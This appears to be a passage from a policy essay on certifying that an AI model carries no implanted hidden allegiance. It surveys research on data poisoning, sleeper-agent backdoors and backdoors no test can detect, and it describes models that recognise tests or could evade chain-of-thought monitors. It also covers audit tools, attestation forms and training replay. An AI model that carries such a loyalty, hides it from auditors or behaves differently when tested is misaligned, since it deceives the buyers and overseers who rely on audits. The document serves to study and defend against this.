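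The planted loyalty was also fragile, activating less reliably in Petri's scenarios than in conversations like those in the model's training data. In three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, it appeared in at most 3 of 100 Petri audits. A loyalty that rarely activates is hard to find but does less harm. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make one more reliable, which might make it both more dangerous and easier for an auditor to trigger by chance.

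They had more success with the training data. They asked a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. Even one such conversation would justify an investigation. But these counts are tiny, and the poisoned examples encouraged extreme acts quite openly.

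### Does access to the weights help?

Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A white-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can and also look inside the model, so the extra access should sometimes help, but so far it has helped less than one might expect.

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, while others, such as flattering the user, were less sinister. The researchers trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each one and make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. They did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of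 the ten guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. One white-box tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models generated false confessions.

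These scores overstate the investigator's ability in one way, because only one of its ten guesses had to be right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. On the other hand, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, was far from the most capable model available, and it often failed to follow up good evidence. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might find much more with the same tools.

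One of the successes is relevant to allegiances because the models involved gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model trained to treat certain people differently may therefore reveal who they are, even if it never admits to favouring them.

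In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues also found black-box methods most effective. They trained models to hide a fact, such as the user's gender, and then tried to extract it. Prefilling worked best, while white-box methods helped consistently but less. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

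In the 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. These backdoors survived safety training, and training against bad behaviour sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. A vendor's statement that it gave a model extensive safety training therefore does not certify that the training removed any hidden behaviour. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, have done better against backdoors.

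Monte MacDiarmid and others later showed that simple probes could detect these sleeper agents. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here for signs that the model is about to misbehave. This is a strong result for a method that needs little compute, but Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether it works on models trained to resist detection. A probe that recognises misbehaviour as it begins is also more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for clearing it before sale, when the auditor may never find the trigger.

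Probes have a mixed record of detecting hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several studies in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors at detecting dishonesty, but also an earlier 2026 test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. Its own probes, trained on a more varied set of falsehoods, reportedly do better at detecting sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. Even a good lie detector might miss a hidden allegiance if the model serves it by giving truthful but selective advice.

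Few people have tried white-box methods on planted loyalties specifically, and Forethought lists this among the work still to do. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed hackathon project, reports that it could tell a loyal model from a clean one by their internal activity when black-box questioning had found almost nothing. But the method needed a clean model trained on closely matched material to compare against, and a vendor that doesn't know whether its model is loyal to anyone is unlikely to have one.

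### Scanning the weights for backdoors

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on three signs. First, when a trigger appears in a prompt, a backdoored model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and the model's answers become much less varied. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and can be led to repeat them. Third, part of a trigger, or a slightly garbled version, often activates the backdoor as well as the whole trigger does.

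The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments. It scores them for these signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

This scanner comes closer than any of the audits above to the virus scanners that software vendors rely on. A vendor could run it on its own weights and certify the result without showing the buyer the weights. But Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It is therefore best suited to the narrowest allegiances, those with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. The largest model Microsoft tested was also much smaller than the ones governments are likely to buy for demanding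 work.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical argument that they can't close them all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can give certain models backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

A developer can deliver a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject", and keep a secret key. With the key, he can change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys such a model to screen returns for fraud. The developer could charge tax evaders for a small edit that gets a fraudulent return through, such as writing "133 E 64th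 St." instead of "133 East 64th Street".

A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. If *h* is the model that honest training would produce and *h̃* is the backdoored one, then for every efficient test *T*,

|Pr[*T*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible,

where *T* = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. A test can still raise alarms, but it will raise them practically as often for honest models. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key.

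The paper proves this for three constructions, each of which assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice.

| Models covered | What the auditor can see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | Forging a digital signature |
| Classifiers trained by one method, Random Fourier Features | The weights and the training data | A problem about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices |
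| Simple networks with one hidden layer | The weights and the training data | Finding a faint pattern planted in random data |

The construction for any classifier uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. To find such an input without the key, an auditor would have to forge a signature. But the proof doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the weights, and they might notice the part that checks for signatures.

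The other two constructions withstand inspection. The developer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Those numbers look random even to an auditor who sees them, so perfect records of the data and code would not expose the tampering. Preventing or detecting it would require somebody else to supply the random numbers or check how the developer chose them.

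None of this shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a deployed language model. The proofs against white-box auditors cover two simple kinds of classifier, not models trained in several stages to write text. And the backdoors respond to inputs that somebody prepared with the key. If a model instead slanted its answers to ordinary questions, an auditor who had an honest version could find examples by comparing the two. The theorem is therefore most relevant to narrow backdoors. But an officer who signs the statement "this model has no hidden behaviour" is denying those too, and can't rely on future tests to justify it in every case.

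In 2024, Andis Draguns and others showed how cryptographic checks could be built into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. They claim that an auditor with the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but they don't claim that the auditor can't tell that something is there. Paul Christiano and others studied a defender who has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They proved that this is feasible for simple enough classes of function but, under a strong cryptographic assumption, not for large circuits in general.

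*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that defenders are better placed when the attacker can teach the model the trigger rule only through examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a secret rule depended on one number in a sequence, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard, both sides did no better than chance.

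However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a vendor that suspects nothing has none. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a known backdoor, so it would help an investigator after an incident more than an officer certifying a model before a sale. It also doesn't apply if the attacker can edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. It therefore offers some reassurance about an outsider who plants ordinary poisoned examples, but much less about an insider or the company's own leadership.

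In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues took a different approach, removing backdoors without finding them. For example, suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user can add *x* and *y* more safely by picking a random number *u*, having the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then having it add the results. Repeating this with different values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

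This works because addition has a simple structure. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a straight-line relationship between inputs and output. For a narrow scoring model of that kind, a vendor might one day certify that it had neutralised any backdoor the model might have had. Nobody knows how to break a question such as "Which supplier should we choose?" into random pieces in the same way.

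### How developers word their own findings

Large developers already publish the results of tests for deception and concealment, but their wording is more cautious than the sentence the buyer wants. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says, "We have not seen evidence" of the model concealing its reasoning within ordinary text. It also says that models of this class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions", where CoT (chain of thought) is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

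OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is useful, but it measures how often the model visibly misbehaved, and an implanted allegiance might never have come up in those tasks.

OpenAI warns of "limitations introduced by evaluation awareness", meaning that a model may recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic also warns that rates of evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5 are "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading the model's reasoning won't always reveal it. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that verbalised awareness is "significantly higher than in prior models". Astra's outputs also mention being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The news site Transformer points out that this makes it hard to tell whether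 the model is safe or merely recognised the test.

Lamerton and Roger planted a hidden loyalty that was meant to activate only if the conversation seemed real and not like a researcher's probe. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its behaviour in tests is not a fair sample of its behaviour in use, so the rule of three gives no useful bound however many prompts the testers try.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. One concern is that the AI models judging the test results came largely from the same family as the model under test and may therefore share its assumptions. If an allegiance had passed from one generation of models to the next, the judges might share that too.

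The quoted statements are about the model's general conduct. None is a denial that somebody planted an allegiance in it, so the officer shouldn't cite "better aligned" as a denial. The developer also ran the tests and wrote up the results itself, so the results are little help to a buyer who suspects the developer's leadership.

### What the officer can sign

The officer can truthfully report what the auditors did and found. For example:

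> "Between 1 and 20 September, an independent auditor with access to the weights tested version 4.2 of this model for loyalty to the thirty principals listed in Annex A, using the methods in Annex B. The auditor found no evidence of loyalty to any of them. The auditor had also planted a loyalty in each of ten models, and the same methods detected it in four."

Whoever signs this statement needs the auditor's report and a hash showing that the vendor is selling the version the auditor tested. The signer doesn't need to know what is in the weights. The statement describes a process, so it stays true even if the model turns out to have a hidden allegiance.

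The buyer needs the sentence about planted loyalties to judge how much weight to give the clean result. Without it, a buyer might assume that the auditor would have found any loyalty in the model. The figure is informative only if the planted loyalties resemble the ones the buyer fears, so the annex should describe how narrow the planted ones were and whether the auditor had trained the models to conceal them.

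The officer should describe the auditor's access in detail, because "access to the weights" could mean a month with a full copy or an afternoon of supervised queries. She should also say whether the auditor saw the training data, whether the vendor could veto any tests or findings, and whether the tested system had the same safeguards and instructions as the one on sale. She should report anything odd that the auditor found and nobody could explain, since "no evidence" of hidden behaviour would otherwise be misleading.

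## Statements about the training process, and records that can prove them

An officer who can't say what is in a model may still be able to say how her company made it. For example, she might certify:

> "Two authorised employees approved every change to the code, data or weights while we trained version 4.2. We logged all access to the code, data and weights. We can account for every training run on our computers between 1 January and 31 August."

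All three sentences are process statements. The vendor can know whether they are true because the events happened on its own systems, involved its own staff and left records at the time. To certify them, the officer needs the approval records, the access logs and truthful answers from the people who keep them. An auditor can examine the same material later.

Approvals are the easiest to check, because the checker only has to see whether each recorded change has two approvers' names. Showing that the list of runs is complete is harder. The vendor could compare the list with the total time its chips were busy. But a vendor with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an unlisted run of 500 chip-hours would be less than 0.001% of that. The comparison would expose a secret pre-training run but would probably miss a little extra fine-tuning. The vendor could prevent unlisted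 runs by configuring its machines to start only jobs on the list.

### From the written procedure to the finished model

Staff do not always follow the procedure. An engineer may approve a colleague's change without reading it, or skip approval in an emergency. If the officer certifies that "our policy requires two people to approve every change", her statement is true even if everybody ignores the policy. "Two people approved every change" is better for the buyer because one skipped approval makes it false. But that statement is still true if the second person approved without looking, so a careful buyer would also ask what the approvers had to check.

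Even if staff follow a good procedure exactly, the model may not turn out as they intended. Two people can approve a collection of web pages without knowing that somebody planted 250 of them, or approve synthetic text that looks ordinary but carries another model's preferences, as in *Phantom Transfer*. They are approving a change to the inputs, and nobody can predict all its effects on the model.

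Process statements therefore tell a buyer most about a lone insider, and much less about poisoned web data or an upstream model.

### The government's form for secure software

The US government has already used process statements on a large scale for ordinary software. In March 2024, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Office of Management and Budget released a common form for them, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*. Starting that June with critical software, agencies were generally supposed to use a company's software only after the company had attested that it followed certain development practices.

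*Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (Higgins and Bradley, 2024) reprinted the final text for the Commerce Department. The signer attested that the company "presently makes consistent use" of practices in four areas. The company had to build software in separate, logged environments with multi-factor authentication, keep records of where its code came from, check for vulnerabilities before each release, and make a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply trustworthy. The signer did not have to promise that the software was free of flaws or malicious code.

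The government softened the form before releasing it, as a comparison with the November 2023 draft of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* shows.

| | Draft | Final form |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief executive or chief operating officer | The chief executive, or an employee he designates who can bind the company |
| "To the best of my knowledge" | In the closing sentence | Before the whole list of practices |
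| Records of where code came from | No limit | "To the greatest extent feasible" |
| Other companies' components inside the product | Not among the exclusions | Excluded, though the signer still attests to a good-faith effort to manage their vulnerabilities |

Each change made the form easier to sign truthfully. The last change would matter most for AI, because a vendor that built its product on another developer's weights could treat those weights as a third-party component.

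The word "presently" would also be a problem in a statement about a model, because the model's pre-training may have ended a year before the sale. The buyer needs a statement in the past tense that names the model's version. Asking about current practice makes sense for software because companies release new versions continually, and the attestation bound the company for later versions until it gave notice that it had stopped the practice.

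A company that preferred not to sign could attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor. A company that couldn't attest to a practice could name the practice, explain how it was managing the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem. This was sensible because it let companies admit a gap without losing the sale. A signer who wilfully gave false or misleading information might be committing a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. But a chief executive who had ordered an implanted allegiance could have signed a form like this without lying, because his company could still have had separate environments, good passwords and excellent logs.

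The requirement lasted less than two years. On 23 January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026; memorandum M-26-05) rescinded the two memoranda that had created it. Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set its own requirements according to risk. Agencies may still use the form and may ask in their contracts for a list of a product's software components. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

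Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the software-security group he directs, did not find the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices the government recommended. Vought's memorandum cites no evidence on whether the form had made software safer. Such an effect would be hard to establish for any process statement, and harder for one about hidden allegiances, which buyers may never discover.

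### What an auditor's opinion covers

A buyer who doubts the vendor's signature can ask for an outside auditor's opinion. The federal form did not specify how sure its outside assessors had to be, but accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of things other than financial statements, the two opinions might read:

An auditor giving reasonable assurance would write, "In our opinion, the vendor followed its approval procedure in training version 4.2, in all material respects." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the vendor did not follow its approval procedure in training version 4.2, in all material respects."

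For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reach a positive conclusion, for instance by inspecting records and repeating some of the checks. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, often mainly asking questions and looking for oddities. An auditor giving a limited opinion does not state that the vendor followed its procedure, and might be able to sign the opinion after looking at very few approvals.

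Even a reasonable-assurance opinion doesn't establish that two people approved every change. Suppose engineers made 40,000 changes, and the auditor examines a random 60 and finds that two people approved each one. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to 5% of the changes, or 2,000, could still lack two approvals. That uncertainty is acceptable for most purposes, but an insider may need only one unapproved change to compromise the model. The auditor should also use software to check all 40,000 changes for two names, though software can't tell whether the approvers read what they approved.

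The buyer and vendor should also agree in advance on what "in all material respects" means. In a financial audit, an error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who use the accounts, so the auditor can ignore small ones. An unapproved edit to a few hundred training examples would look small by any ordinary measure, so the buyer should have the contract state that any unapproved change to the weights or the post-training data is material.

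SOC 2 reports, which BSA wanted contractors to be able to rely on, also come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the opinion also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Only a Type 2 report helps a buyer who wants to know whether staff followed the written procedure. Neither opinion is about the model. Auditors commonly warn in these reports that controls can fail if employees collude or managers override them.

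### Signed weights and tamper-evident logs

Some records let a buyer check part of the vendor's account without relying on anyone's opinion. The simplest is a digital signature on the weights. The vendor hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that their copy is the file that was signed. A signature is more secure than a hash alone, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the published hash too.

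A valid signature proves that somebody with the vendor's key signed this exact file. The officer can therefore certify that "the file we delivered is the one we released as version 4.2". Like a bare hash, though, a signature doesn't reveal changes made before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its updates. The company then signed the updates, so thousands of customers installed malicious software with a genuine signature.

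Logs cover the period before release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs together with access controls and programmes for detecting disloyal employees. The logging system can make tampering evident by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Altering an entry then invalidates every hash after it. An attacker could recompute those hashes, but the change would still be detectable if someone outside the attacker's control held a copy of one of the originals. Such a log can prove that nobody has edited its entries, but not that they were true when the system wrote them or that it recorded everything.

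### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce evidence of the software they run. When a protected job starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A buyer who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and conclude that a genuine chip loaded that software. If the training program also records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it writes, the vendor can link the weights to the program and dataset that produced them. An insider would then find it much harder to swap in a different program unnoticed.

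Hardware attestation proves that specific code ran, but not what that code does. The chip would sign the hash of a program that trains the model to favour a foreign ministry, so somebody still has to read the code and the data. A large training run also uses thousands of chips, and the vendor has to link all their records. Anything that happens to the weights on a machine outside the system goes unrecorded.

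Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's key staying secret. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors through physical attacks, and a vendor that trains in its own data centre has full physical access to the hardware. Attestation is therefore better at ruling out forgery by an employee with only remote access than forgery by the vendor itself.

### Replaying the training

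A buyer would ideally like proof that the declared data and code produced the weights on sale. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines this problem and proposes a partial solution, in which the vendor gives a verifier a transcript of the training run containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints.

The verifier can load one checkpoint, train on the data that the transcript lists next, and see how close the result comes to the next checkpoint. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the two reported checkpoints and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's own result, the error is

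‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖),

which is the distance between the two results as a fraction of how far the weights moved. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below some tolerance.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less for the other segments. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen. The verifier can measure this improvement on a small sample at each checkpoint, and won't find it if the vendor made up the checkpoint.

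The vendor must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document then scrambles the order. The requirement is meant to stop a dishonest vendor from starting with the finished weights and working backwards to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced them.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, these tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs and others with invented checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers similar checks for treaties between states, explains that retraining randomly chosen segments would probably miss a joined transcript, because the only discrepancy is at the join. A verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. With a 1% sample of the data,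 the new tests used about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any retraining.

The tests were much weaker against small amounts of undeclared data. The memorisation test can't find such data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. When the researchers added 5% of extra data from a different source to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far and retraining exposed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Their GPT-2 run processed 491,520 tokens in each of its 18,000 steps, so the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, about 420,000 tokens in total, would fit into a single step.

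The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because those answers and scores don't exist until training is under way. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, where an insider has some of the best opportunities.

### Exact replay, and how far it has come

The verifier needs a tolerance because honest reruns don't match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digit, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. A vendor can hide a small change to the weights inside the tolerance. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that vendors sign a combined hash of the starting weights, data and settings so that a verifier could rerun the training later, but it assumed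 that the rerun would give an identical result.

Several groups have since made that assumption true for small models. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared the rounding decisions with the verifier. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, wrote a library that adds numbers in the same fixed order on every supported chip and computes each random number from its position in a sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many machines take part. Anyone can rerun a training step on a single NVIDIA, Apple or ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit. They released the pre-training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

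*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. The company first seals its records. A public source of random numbers then picks the steps to check, so the company can't know in advance which ones will be checked. In a test with 20 steps, the researchers faked step 7. The random selection happened to include that step, and replaying it exposed the fake.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replay with a signed record of every step. At each update, the system stores a compact fingerprint of the weights, designed to change even if a cheat alters only a few of them. An auditor can also ask whether a given text was in the training data.

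| Work | Largest model | How closely the rerun matches | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (2023) | 1 billion parameters | Approximately | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | 117 million | Exactly, on three types of NVIDIA chip | Much less storage and time than cryptographic proofs |
| Liu and Sharma (2026) | 2 billion | Fingerprints at every step, with some steps replayed | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
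| Donaghy and colleagues (2026) | 1.6 billion | Exactly, on chips from different makers | Some loss of speed |
| *ReplayAudit* (2026) | 14 billion | Exactly | 5.5 seconds a step during training |

The growth since 2023 is impressive, but the 14-billion-parameter result covers only 300 steps of fine-tuning, which is less than half an hour. Nobody has publicly done this for a model as large as those governments are likely to buy for demanding work. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to use in training systems optimised for speed, and a large developer would have to train more slowly for the whole run.

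Checking enough steps also takes a lot of computation, because the arithmetic is the same as for sampling documents. Replaying 300 random steps gives a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects 1% of the steps, but if it affects one step in 100,000, even 1,000 replays give only a 1% chance. Being certain requires replaying every step, which takes about as much computation as the original training. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing this work among many volunteers who each check a few steps. That could work for a model whose data and weights are public, but a vendor with trade secrets would need a verifier it trusted with all of them.

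### Proof without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof would let the vendor show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The proof is a short mathematical one that anyone can check. In principle, a vendor could publish commitments (which work like hashes) to its data and weights, and prove that the declared training program produced those weights from that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the vendor does this and can later answer an auditor's questions with zero-knowledge proofs.

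The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. That is progress, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is tens of thousands of times larger.

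Liang and colleagues avoided the computational burden by proving a model's test score instead. In their system, the vendor first commits to its finished weights. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the vendor proves what score those weights achieve. The vendor can't swap in a better-behaved model or tune the weights to the test after seeing the questions. In a prototype, the main calculations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

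This system would help an officer certify a test result without giving the auditor the weights. However, the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so she would also have to establish how closely that copy matches the product. Despite having "proof of training" in its name, the system gives no evidence of how the model was trained. If the auditor doesn't know what triggers a disloyal model's allegiance, the vendor can still prove that the model got a perfect score.

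### Who checks the tools?

All of these records depend on tools, such as the signing software, the training library and the chip. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how badly relying on tools can go wrong.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run. Someone could alter a compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice. So Thompson's compiler also recognised its own source code, and added both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the tampering from the source. A reader would find nothing wrong in either program's source code, but anyone who compiled them with the existing compiler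 would get the compromised versions again.

The same argument applies to a verifier who reruns a vendor's training with the vendor's own software. If the software secretly adjusts the weights, it will do so in the rerun too, and the two results will match. The buyer then has to trust the tools instead of the model. Liu and Sharma's system, for instance, relies on a small program that runs on the trainer's own machines and signs the record. They assume that the trainer can't forge or alter the program's behaviour. That may be reasonable if the trainer is a researcher who wants a good place on a leaderboard, but a large vendor or a state could put far more effort into trying.

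David A. Wheeler published the best-known reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. In his method, diverse double-compiling, a checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent source. The resulting compiler should do the same job as the suspect one, but its instructions will differ because two compilers rarely translate code in the same way. The checker then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. The final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit if the suspect was faithfully compiled from its source, and will differ if the suspect contains Thompson's trick.

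The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the checker can repeat the test with a third. But a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source itself contains malicious instructions, the test will still pass, and someone would have to read the source to find them.

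*OPEN-1B* is the nearest thing to Wheeler's test for training. To go undetected, a tampered chip would have to produce the same result as chips from other makers, which is unlikely unless someone tampered with them all. But every replay uses Gensyn's library, so tampering in the library could affect the result on every chip. A closer equivalent would need a second team to write its own library to the same arithmetic rules, which would be a lot of work but seems feasible.

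Developers also use models to make other models, which is a harder problem. An existing model may write training examples, filter data or grade the new model's answers, and it could pass on an allegiance much as Thompson's compiler passed on its alterations. A replay that uses the same synthetic text will reproduce the compromised model exactly. To imitate Wheeler, the vendor would have to generate the text again with an unrelated model and repeat the training. But different text produces different weights, so the vendor could not expect an exact match.

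The vendor could only compare how the two models behave. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar approach, training several models on different data and investigating any whose answers stand out, but warns that this is complex and may not be practical for lower-risk uses. Training a second large language model might nearly double the cost. The two models would also differ in many harmless ways, and a narrow allegiance would show up only if the comparison included its trigger. If both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages, they might behave the same way, and the comparison would miss the problem. Using independent tools reduces how much a buyer has to trust any one of them, but nobody has a test for training as decisive as Wheeler's.

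### When every approval is genuine

Suppose a vendor's chief executive secretly owns part of a software company and wants the model to favour that company's products. He tells the head of post-training to add 5,000 example conversations in which the assistant compares several products and recommends the company's. Two authorised employees approve the change, titled "improve product comparisons". The system logs everyone who opens the files, and the vendor adds the run to the list. An auditor examines the approvals and gives reasonable assurance. A verifier replays every step and gets exactly the same weights, and the vendor signs them.

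The officer could truthfully sign every process statement in the certificate at the start of this section, and the model would still have an implanted allegiance. Approval procedures are meant to stop people from acting without authority, but the chief executive has authority. The replay proves that the declared examples produced the weights, as he intended.

Good records still restrict him. Without them, he could order an engineer to alter the weights without leaving a trace. If a verifier can replay the whole run, the 5,000 conversations have to be in the declared data, where an auditor may read them now and an investigator can find them later. He also needs people to write and approve the conversations, and some of those people may work out their purpose. They could then become witnesses or bring a case themselves under the False Claims Act.

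The buyer can ask for process statements that don't depend on the chief executive's authority. The vendor could certify that an outside reviewer, whom the chief executive can't dismiss, read all the post-training data and the written reason for each dataset. It could also certify that its logs go straight to an outside party as the system writes them, or that any employee can report a concern directly to the buyer. The officer can know whether these statements are true as easily as she can for statements about approvals. A reviewer might still miss the allegiance, since each conversation could pass for ordinary advice. But 5,000 recommendations of the same company would be fairly obvious to someone looking for a pattern.

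If the chief executive signs the certificate in answer to a question about hidden allegiances, a court could still treat his silence about his own order as a half-truth, as in *Escobar*. That argument would be harder to make against an officer who signed the same certificate without knowing about the order.

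## Whether any truthful statement can exclude an undetected allegiance

The contracts officer can truthfully sign statements about files, tests and approvals, but an implanted allegiance could survive all of them. Perhaps nobody has found the right wording yet. There is also an argument that no such wording exists:

1. An honest certification asserts no more than the signer's evidence supports.
2. That evidence consists of records, inspection of the data, tests of the model, and what people say when the signer asks them.
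3. If the signer can't detect the allegiance, all of this evidence would look the same whether or not the model had one.
4. So no honest certification establishes that the model has no allegiance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an officer who wants to sign a flat denial must dispute at least one of them. Each is open to at least one good objection.

### Promising more than the evidence shows

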